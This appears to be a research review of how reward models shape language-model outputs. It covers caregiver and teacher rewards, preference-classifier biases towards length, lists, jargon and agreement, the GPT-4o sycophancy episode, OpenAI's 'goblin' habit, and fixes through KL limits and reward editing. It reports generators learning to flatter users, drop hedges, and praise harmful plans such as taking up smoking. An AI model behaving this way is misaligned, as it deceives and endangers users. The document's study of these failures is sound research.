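The largest effect in the experiment was that the semantic contingency reward made the model's sentences less grammatical. Liu and colleagues had expected this reward to help, because caregivers should find well-formed sentences easier to understand and respond to. They suggest that reformulations might be responsible. A caregiver who hears "he a lion" may well answer "he is a lion", correcting the error but keeping the meaning. Because the reply is very similar to the child's sentence, the ungrammatical sentence gets a high score.

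The same exchange has a structural alignment score of 1/3. "He a lion" contains the pairs pronoun–article and article–noun, while "he is a lion" contains three pairs, of which only article–noun is shared. If the child had said "he is a lion" and received the same reply, the score would have been 1. Reformulations that add a missing word therefore count against an error under structural alignment but count in its favour under semantic contingency. This fits the results, in which the two rewards pushed grammaticality in opposite directions.

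The semantic generator's printed errors are also consistent with this. They are "he a lion", "where is baby sheep?", "what is big truck?" and "a big flower red". The first three are each missing a small grammatical word, which a caregiver can easily supply in a reply. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (Bala, Heim and colleagues) treats such reformulation as one of four types of caregiver feedback in its annotated conversations.

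But missing words have at least two other possible causes. The first is the reward for content words. Dropping "is" from "he is a lion" keeps the topic and raises the share of content words, so a reward model that has learned to favour a higher share might score the shorter version higher even if caregivers never reformulated anything.

The second is the child's age. Younger children leave out more words, and their caregivers may stay closer to what they say. Bala and colleagues found that the frequency and complexity of feedback change as children develop. The reward model isn't given the child's age, but a sentence can contain clues to it. "He a lion" sounds like a two-year-old, and if two-year-olds tend to get closely related replies, the reward model would give it a high score and the generator would learn to sound younger.

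One could test the reformulation explanation by retraining the reward model without the exchanges in which the caregiver repeats the child's words in corrected form. If grammaticality still fell, reformulations could not be the main cause. Repeating the analysis within narrow age bands would test whether age explains the fall. Liu and colleagues offer their explanation as a possibility and leave these tests to future studies, so the fall in grammaticality is much better established than its cause.

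### Rewards from a teacher model

Some researchers use a larger language model as a teacher instead of predicting how a caregiver would reply. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They then tried to make the model, in the role of the child, reply more appropriately to the caregiver.

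They ran PPO with four rewards. The first two compared the generator's reply with one written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the same caregiver sentence. The first counted shared words, and the second measured similarity of meaning using the same embedding model as Liu and colleagues. The third was a judge model's rating of each reply from 0 to 5 for fluency and fit. The fourth was based on the probability the teacher assigned to the reply, compared with ten replies of its own.

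They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies by raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. It needs no separate reward model and no samples from the generator during training. The better reply was the child's actual reply, and the worse one was a random child's sentence with the same number of words. In a second version, the teacher wrote the better replies.

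Most of the tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences. The dialogue test uses held-out pairs of a real reply and a random one, like those in the DPO training data. Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow what happens to objects in a text. All figures are percentages.

| Training | BLiMP | Zorro | Dialogue pairs | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 30.7 |
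| DPO, real replies | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 32.7 |
| DPO, teacher's replies | 55.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 31.3 |
| PPO, shared words | 55.1 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 16.2 |
| PPO, similar meaning | 56.4 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 34.6 |
| PPO, judge's rating | 55.3 | 65.2 | 60.6 | 36.0 |
| PPO, teacher's confidence | 55.1 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The four PPO rewards were meant to make the model's replies more appropriate, but none made it better at recognising a real reply. DPO on children's real replies improved recognition by about 4 percentage points. The comparison favours DPO, which was trained on exactly the task in the test, while the PPO models were trained to satisfy a teacher. When DPO used the teacher's replies instead of children's, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Real data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

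The reward for shared words did the most damage, almost halving the entity tracking score. A generator can earn part of this reward with common words that are likely to appear in any reply, regardless of who is doing what to which object. Entity tracking improved with the other three PPO rewards, though none of them targeted it. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) saw a similar rise, from 30.3% to 33.1%, after using a teacher's scores to train a small model to tell stories. Scores on most of their other language tests hardly changed. They think storytelling requires a model to keep track of characters and objects, which is plausible but does not explain why Padovani and colleagues got a similar improvement from short replies.

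Some of the PPO runs were also unstable. The judge's average rating rose by only about half a point and started to fall after roughly 3,000 steps, so Padovani and colleagues evaluated that model at step 5,000. The judge almost never gave a 0 or a 5, so the generator had little difference between good and bad replies to learn from. The judge also had instructions to mark down very short answers, while the teacher in the other runs had instructions to keep its answers short and child-like. Padovani and colleagues did not search extensively for good training settings, and they warn that a single reference reply may be a poor guide when many different replies would be acceptable. Their results are therefore weak evidence against these rewards in general.

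Rewarding communicative success has had similar results. Padovani and colleagues describe an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues in which one language model summarised a passage and a second, frozen model had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right. Training changed how it wrote, but its scores on linguistic tests did not improve. A summary can contain the answer and still be badly written, so this reward does little to encourage good grammar directly.

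In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues had a tiny GPT-2 play a child in conversation with Google's Gemini, which played the parent and rated how understandable each of the child's sentences was. They told Gemini that a sentence could be understandable without being well formed. The ratings rose during training, and the sentences became more like those of real children. On a test of word endings, where the model has to prefer "two wugs" to "two wug", it got 5 of 11 items right before training and 4 after. The ratings are weak evidence of better communication, because Gemini supplied both the reward and the final measure. The similarity to children's speech is more convincing, because it also appeared when measured with an embedding model not used in training.

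### Why the grammar tests did not improve

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, none of the five caregiver rewards reliably raised scores on BLiMP or Zorro, although two of them clearly made the generated sentences more grammatical. The direct grammar reward did raise the scores, which shows that the training method can pass on this kind of knowledge. However, its reward model had learned from the datasets behind the tests, so rewards based on caregiver responses such as "what?" should not be expected to produce comparable gains.

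A generator can produce a higher share of grammatical sentences without learning any grammar, simply by writing more sentences of the easier types. In an invented example, 30% of its sentences name something, as in "he is a turtle", and 90% of those are grammatical, compared with 60% of the others. The overall rate is 69%. If training raises the share of naming sentences to 55% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 76.5%. This gain of 7.5 percentage points is about as large as the one from structural alignment, although the generator is no better at any type of sentence. The printed samples suggest a similar shift towards easier sentences. Measuring grammaticality separately for each sentence type would show how much of the real gain comes from this shift.

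Such a shift does not affect minimal pairs, because both sentences in a minimal pair are of the same type. Under the formula for the ideal generator, training changes the odds between the two sentences only if the reward model scores them differently. For "the dogs in the park are jumping" and "the dog in the park are jumping", the structural labels provide little basis for different scores. Ordinary part-of-speech tags mark both "dog" and "dogs" as nouns, so the two sentences contain the same pairs, and any reply aligns equally well with both.

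A model that mostly produces sentences like "that is a duck" will rarely put a phrase like "in the park" between a subject and its verb, so it will rarely get feedback on agreement across such a phrase. The tests also cover different errors from those that children make. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's errors in the annotated conversations leave out a required element, as in "need some milk", and that BLiMP and Zorro do not target this kind of error. A generator could therefore have learned something about missing words that the tests would not detect.

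The gap between writing and recognising good sentences also appears without reinforcement learning. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained models of the same design on 10 million words each, one on speech to children and another on educational web pages. They had both models complete sentence openings that children often use, such as "I like to play with my", and a language model judged the results. The model trained on speech to children completed 92.8% of them acceptably, and the web-trained model 44.1%. The web-trained model scored higher on BLiMP, with 68.0% against 63.7%, and on a test only of agreement, with 91.0% against 58.6%.

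Bunzeck and Zarrieß observe that the web-trained models attempt overly complex sentences, while the model trained on speech to children sticks to simple patterns that it can complete. When they used openings from web pages instead, that model scored only 44.1%, still above the web-trained model's 21.1%. The ability to write acceptable sentences thus depends heavily on which sentences a model has to write, and a generator that is free to write any sentence can avoid the hard ones.

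Liu and colleagues propose building new tests around the errors that children and models make. A minimal pair such as "he is a lion" and "he a lion" would be a natural candidate. A generator's preference for the first sentence should grow if structural alignment teaches it to include the verb, and shrink if semantic contingency rewards leaving it out.

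## Preference and user-approval classifiers in large assistants

Large assistants learn mainly from preference classifiers, which are trained on comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. Some also learn from classifiers that predict whether a user will like a reply. Both kinds of reward have changed the style of widely used chatbots, and Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of these changes in their own.

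### A classifier of pairs

A preference classifier outputs a score for each reply, but it learns by answering a two-way question: which of these replies did the person choose? With y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is the logistic loss, which two-class sentiment classifiers also use. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models whose score is w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Subtracting the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's gives w·(h⁺ − h⁻), because b cancels. The reward model is therefore a classifier whose input is the difference between two texts. Anything that tends to separate chosen replies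 from rejected ones gets weight, whether it is accuracy or the use of bullet points.

A mild preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the generator. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of replies from a popular public preference dataset and found that when only one reply used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score lists higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. If 20% of the reference model's replies contain a list, then under the formula for the ideal generator, that share rises to 32% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1.

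### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer replies. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They grouped replies from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each bin. Any gain within a bin could not come from a shift to longer replies.

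They also trained generators with a reward based only on how close a reply was to a target length. Language models, used in place of human raters, compared the trained generators' replies with the starting model's.

| Preferences | Mean tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
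| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Stack probably looks better because its replies started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Even if the simulated raters favour long replies, that can't fully explain the wins from the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the generator trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the generator had to become more descriptive to write longer replies. Without the penalty, the generator won 53%.

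The reward models relied heavily on reply length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer and shorter replies were preferred equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

Developers have since curated their data against long replies, and some reward models now favour short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often, which means padding could make a correct answer score below a wrong one.

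On ordinary replies, longer texts still tend to score higher. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five candidate replies each. The longest reply scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% by chance, and *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That conclusion is fair for picking one reply from five, but under the covariance rule, even a modest correlation lengthens replies if training continues long enough with a weak penalty.

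Judge models also differ in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one reply was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where positive scores favour the longer reply and zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Changing the judge could therefore change whether replies drift longer or shorter.

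### Lists, jargon and vagueness

To isolate one feature at a time, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to add it, for example by turning prose into a list. They then had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair showed the effects of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

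The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1%. Their choices matched people's most often on lists, because people preferred lists nearly as often. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

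The training data only partly explain this. When only one reply contained jargon, annotators chose that reply slightly more often than the other (54.4% of the time). Bharadwaj and colleagues think people may notice jargon more, and like it less, when it is the only difference between two replies. In ordinary pairs, jargon appears alongside other qualities, such as expertise, and a reward model can learn to attribute their value to the jargon.

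These percentages measure how often one version scored higher than the other, but not by how much. A reward model that gave every list a bonus of 0.001 would favour lists in nearly every pair of equal quality, yet training with it would hardly make lists more common.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to bias a reward model significantly. Newer audits look for patterns that nobody has listed in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies and kept those that survived counterfactual tests. This left six suspected biases, including ones towards redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

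### Hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. Hedging correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a reward can teach a generator to sound certain whether or not it is right.

They also tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user, using only questions that each model got right when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%.

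Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested preferences for flattery. People chose the more flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. Three commercial judge models chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

A reward model's scores can vary with which language model a text resembles. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each reply was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

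### Simulated users who want encouragement

Researchers can see which features earn approval by reading replies that a generator wrote while being trained to win it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward came from a Llama model that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they approved of replies that pleased them in the short term but harmed them later. One user wanted to take up smoking to stay thin for modelling, and a sample reply called the idea "really smart and empowered".

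A linear regression fitted to 15,636 replies to gameable users predicted the reward from a separate judge's harm rating and nine simple text features, such as the number of questions and the rate of cautious phrases. The table gives the share of the variation in reward that each version of the regression explained.

| Setting | Harm rating only | Harm rating and text features |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on starting something risky | 29.1% | 47.7% |
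| Therapy-style chat | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| Political opinions | 65.2% | 69.8% |

Refusals and cautious phrases such as "before making" were associated with lower reward in all three settings. In therapy-style chat, caution predicted reward more strongly than harm did. Asking the user questions was associated with higher reward in both advice settings. For risky steps, the association came from questions beginning with words like "what" and "how", while in therapy-style chat it came from the total number of question marks.

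Eshuijs and colleagues also measured the sentiment of the first two sentences because they had noticed very positive openings in some high-scoring replies, but their discussion does not list openings among the strong predictors. On politics, words like "however" raised the reward. This surprised the researchers because these users wanted agreement, but many sampled replies mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right. Lists and bold text lowered the reward for advice on risky steps, possibly because they seem impersonal, so the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found is not universal.

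The researchers chose the regression's features after looking at replies whose reward did not match their harm rating, which probably makes the fit look better than it is. The regression also describes which replies scored well, not which features became more common during training. A second language model's ratings of how satisfying a reply was often differed from the simulated user's.

### Hearts and goodbyes

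Meta's experiment with heart emojis measured changes in the output during live use. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart classifier, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The base rate was 0.1%, so the 28% rise is about one extra heart per 3,600 replies.

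The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. One of the two trained versions answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

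Questions were associated with higher reward from Eshuijs and colleagues' simulated users but became rarer in training with Meta's heart classifier. Both rewards are proxies for user approval. However, a simulated user rates every reply, whereas real users mostly give hearts when they are about to leave, and a question keeps the conversation going.

The replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the moderate weight and 16% at the high one. Length changed by no more than 2%, which fits the covariance rule, because Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the heart classifier's scores had little correlation with length.

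### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

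OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about approval rewards than Meta's experiment, because it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

How the tests failed is better documented. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The user test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the reward came from, so it was not a held-out evaluator. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI has since added such a test.

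### Goblins

A much narrower side effect appeared in later ChatGPT models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy reply was roughly 80 times as likely as any other to use the word.

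OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI's researchers examined, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a trained classifier or a judge model.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them, which can happen when all prompts share one set of weights. OpenAI also says that replies written during reinforcement learning were later used as examples in ordinary training, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

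OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and goblins appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool. Removing a faulty reward may not be enough if outputs it reinforced have already entered the next model's training data.

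### Length penalties

An obvious way to discourage long replies is to subtract reward for length. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023, but training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, replies averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary PPO replies in 44% of comparisons.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the side effects of a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

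Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to give hedged text lower scores anyway, so dropping hedges shortens the text without lowering the reward. It is less clear why accuracy fell so far. The experiment used only one small generator and one reward model, though with four runs at each setting.

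Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature. They prove that scores on a fixed set of texts cannot show which of the two happened. In their example, the same corrected reward gets identical benchmark results but succeeds with one reference model and does harm with another. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the output.

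### Counterfactual training data

Another approach trains the reward model not to favor a particular feature, such as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had the feature, rewrote the rejected reply to add it, and kept the preference label. In the jargon pairs, for instance, the plain reply is still labeled as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

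The extra training reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these two features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a generator with the corrected rewards.

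### Editing the reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues change only the weights w and leave the rest of the reward model alone. For each attribute, such as length, they train a detector that returns a number z, and compute C, the covariance between z and each number in h. The edit is

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

where λ is the strength of the edit. The covariance between the score and the attribute is w·C, and at λ = 1 the edit makes it zero. By the covariance rule, this removes the push towards more of the attribute as long as the texts resemble those used to compute C. Once training changes the texts, the covariance can return.

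The hardest test by Liu, Miao and colleagues consists of pairs in which the human choice conflicts with surface style. Five reward models agreed with people on an average of only 32.8% of these pairs, and on 50.8% after the models were edited. The researchers then trained two generators with GRPO, one using the original version of a reward model and the other using its edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

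| Generator | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering quality. Lamparth and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, but the comparison leaves out confidence, the feature that rose when they penalized length.

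Fein and colleagues use a similar edit, which removes one direction from h instead of changing w. Removing the length direction slightly raised accuracy on school mathematics when choosing the best of 64 replies, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for agreement with the user. Whenever the edit made reward models agree less often with users who were wrong, it also made them agree less often with users who were right, or did other damage.

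## Limits on drift, and what a higher score costs in fluency and variety

To edit a reward model, researchers have to know which feature it overrates. They can apply a KL penalty without knowing this, because it discourages every change to the generator's word probabilities, wanted or not. The penalty also lowers the score, more so when the researchers allow less drift.

Ziegler and colleagues plotted part of this trade-off when they tested their method with a sentiment classifier. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. The reward was the classifier's log odds that the whole passage was positive. The researchers trained generators with different limits on drift and plotted each one's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. The reward kept rising as the drift increased. They report that the samples also became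 less natural, but the plot doesn't show by how much.

In these experiments, the penalty discouraged the generator from settling on a few outputs and kept its texts close to those for which the reward model's scores were meaningful. When Ziegler and colleagues moved on to human judgments of style, they also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because they had asked the labellers to judge only style.

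### One charge per token

Because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the generator is writing a film review.

1. The generator samples the next token. After "highly" it picks "recommended", which had a probability of 0.60.
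2. The reference model receives the same text and returns its own probability for that token, say 0.20.
3. The charge is 0.1 × log(0.60/0.20), or 0.11. The training procedure subtracts it from the reward at that token.
4. After the last token, the classifier scores the whole review, and the procedure adds this score to the last token's reward.

If the generator picks a token to which it gives a lower probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. The average penalty over many samples still tends to be positive, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does.

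The average charge has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]-H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first part measures how unlikely the generator's texts are under the reference model, and H is the generator's entropy, which is high when its choices are hard to predict. The penalty therefore favours both variety and text that is likely under the reference model. Because it doesn't fix either one separately, a generator can lose some variety and compensate by writing text that is more likely under the reference model.

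### Adjusting the weight to reach a target

Choosing β in advance is awkward, because it does not determine how far the generator will drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose the distance and let β vary. After each batch, the procedure measures the KL divergence and updates β:

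$$e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+K e)$$

where K was 0.1. For their human sentiment task the target was 10 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the measured value is 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If it is 15, the raw error of 0.5 exceeds the cap of 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If it is 9, β falls by 1%. The small steps prevent one unusual batch from changing the penalty much.

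Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so the tokens the generator writes are typically about 1.5 times as likely under its own probabilities as under the reference model's. This leaves a lot of room for side effects. If a feature appears in a share p of the reference model's texts, a generator that always includes it and otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of log(1/p). For a phrase that appears in 5% of the reference model's reviews, this is only 3.0 nats. A target of 10 nats would allow the generator to always include a feature that the reference model produces once in 22,000 texts.

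The limit caps the total drift but does not control which changes make it up. Training tends to favour the changes that raise the score most for a given amount of drift, and adding a stock phrase can be one of them.

### Film reviews with and without a limit

Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the trade-off between a higher score and the text's fluency and variety. In their film-review task, GPT-2 received up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote 48 more. They used the same rule for adjusting β, with four targets, including an infinite one that removed the limit on drift. Each result is an average over five random seeds. For comparison, they also trained a model to imitate only positive reviews.

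| Training | Target KL | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Imitation | – | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO | 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO | no limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Their formula defines the target per token, so a target of 0.1 corresponds to 4.8 nats over a 48-token continuation. Per token, this is about a quarter of the drift that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. Distinct-2 covers the whole set of outputs here.

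PPO with a target of 0.1 raised sentiment by 0.11 over the untrained model. Removing the limit raised it by a further 0.24, about twice as much, but worsened perplexity and distinct-2 by about five times as much. At least by these measures, the model therefore lost more than twice as much fluency and variety for each extra point of sentiment.

Without a limit on drift, the model wrote phrases such as "worth watching" whatever the review was about. Given a prompt about the bleak realism of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, it repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" and gave ratings of 4 out of 5 and 5 out of 5. With a limit, its continuation of the same prompt was more connected to the film, but it also ended by recommending the DVD, with three exclamation marks.

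These runs were also short. If one training step is one token, as the paper's definitions imply, the 64,000 steps amount to about 1,300 continuations, compared with 2 million for Ziegler and colleagues. Longer training without a limit on drift would probably have reduced variety further.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency here. Training to imitate real reviews raised it more than PPO with a limit did, although real reviews are hardly less fluent than GPT-2's text. Perplexity was measured with GPT-2, the model that training started from, and text closer to real film reviews can be less predictable to GPT-2 without being worse. The KL penalty also directly discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model, which partly explains the low perplexity in the limited runs.

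### What human raters noticed

Crowdworkers provided a more independent check. Three people rated each of 100 continuations per system from 1 to 5.

| Text | Coherence | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Imitation | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO with a limit | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| PPO without a limit | 3.16 | 4.36 |
| Real reviews | 4.13 | 3.01 |

With a limit on drift, PPO made the text significantly more positive, and the small drop in coherence was not statistically significant. Without a limit, the gain in sentiment was 2.6 times as large and the loss of coherence 3.2 times as large. The trade-off therefore seems milder in the human ratings than in perplexity and distinct-2. But the raters judged one continuation at a time, so they had little chance to notice that many reviews used the same phrases.

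The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 across the systems and both questions. Averaging 300 ratings per system reduces the noise. The large difference in sentiment between the two PPO versions is hard to explain by chance, but differences of a few hundredths mean very little.

### A better start and a better classifier

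Combining imitation with reinforcement learning gave a somewhat better trade-off. When Ramamurthy and colleagues ran PPO on the model that had already imitated positive reviews, with a target of 0.1, sentiment reached 0.626 and distinct-2 was 0.307. Both were higher than with PPO alone, but so was perplexity, at 35.0. Without a limit on drift, this version still deteriorated, as perplexity rose to 42.9 and distinct-2 fell to 0.233.

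The starting point matters more when the untrained model is bad at the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues also trained models to write a sentence from a set of concepts and to describe table cells, rewarding overlap with human text. The untrained model could barely do either task, so penalizing drift from it was counterproductive, and the trained model repeated parts of its input. Training by imitation first, and penalizing drift from the resulting model instead, reduced the problem.

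Ziegler and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained summarisers with a preference classifier. A summariser trained from GPT-2 without first imitating human summaries copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. One that had first imitated human summaries did so 30% and 6% of the time. But the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate for the model that copied most, compared with 20 of 30 for the one that began with imitation. They suggest that labellers may have rewarded copying because it's easy to check.

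Training the reward classifier on more labels also reduced the loss of fluency. On film reviews, PPO reached about the same sentiment score with a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled reviews as with one trained on 20,000 (0.598 and 0.605, both measured by the classifier trained on the full data). But perplexity was 35.9 with the smaller training set and 33.5 with the larger one. Measuring only sentiment would have hidden most of the benefit of the extra labels.

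### Giving early words less credit

Fluency also depends on how the training procedure credits each token with the final score. With a discount factor γ, a token k steps before the end gets credit for γ^k of the score. Every token gets full credit at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.95 the first of 48 tokens gets only about 9%.

| Discount factor | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.304 |
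| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.295 |

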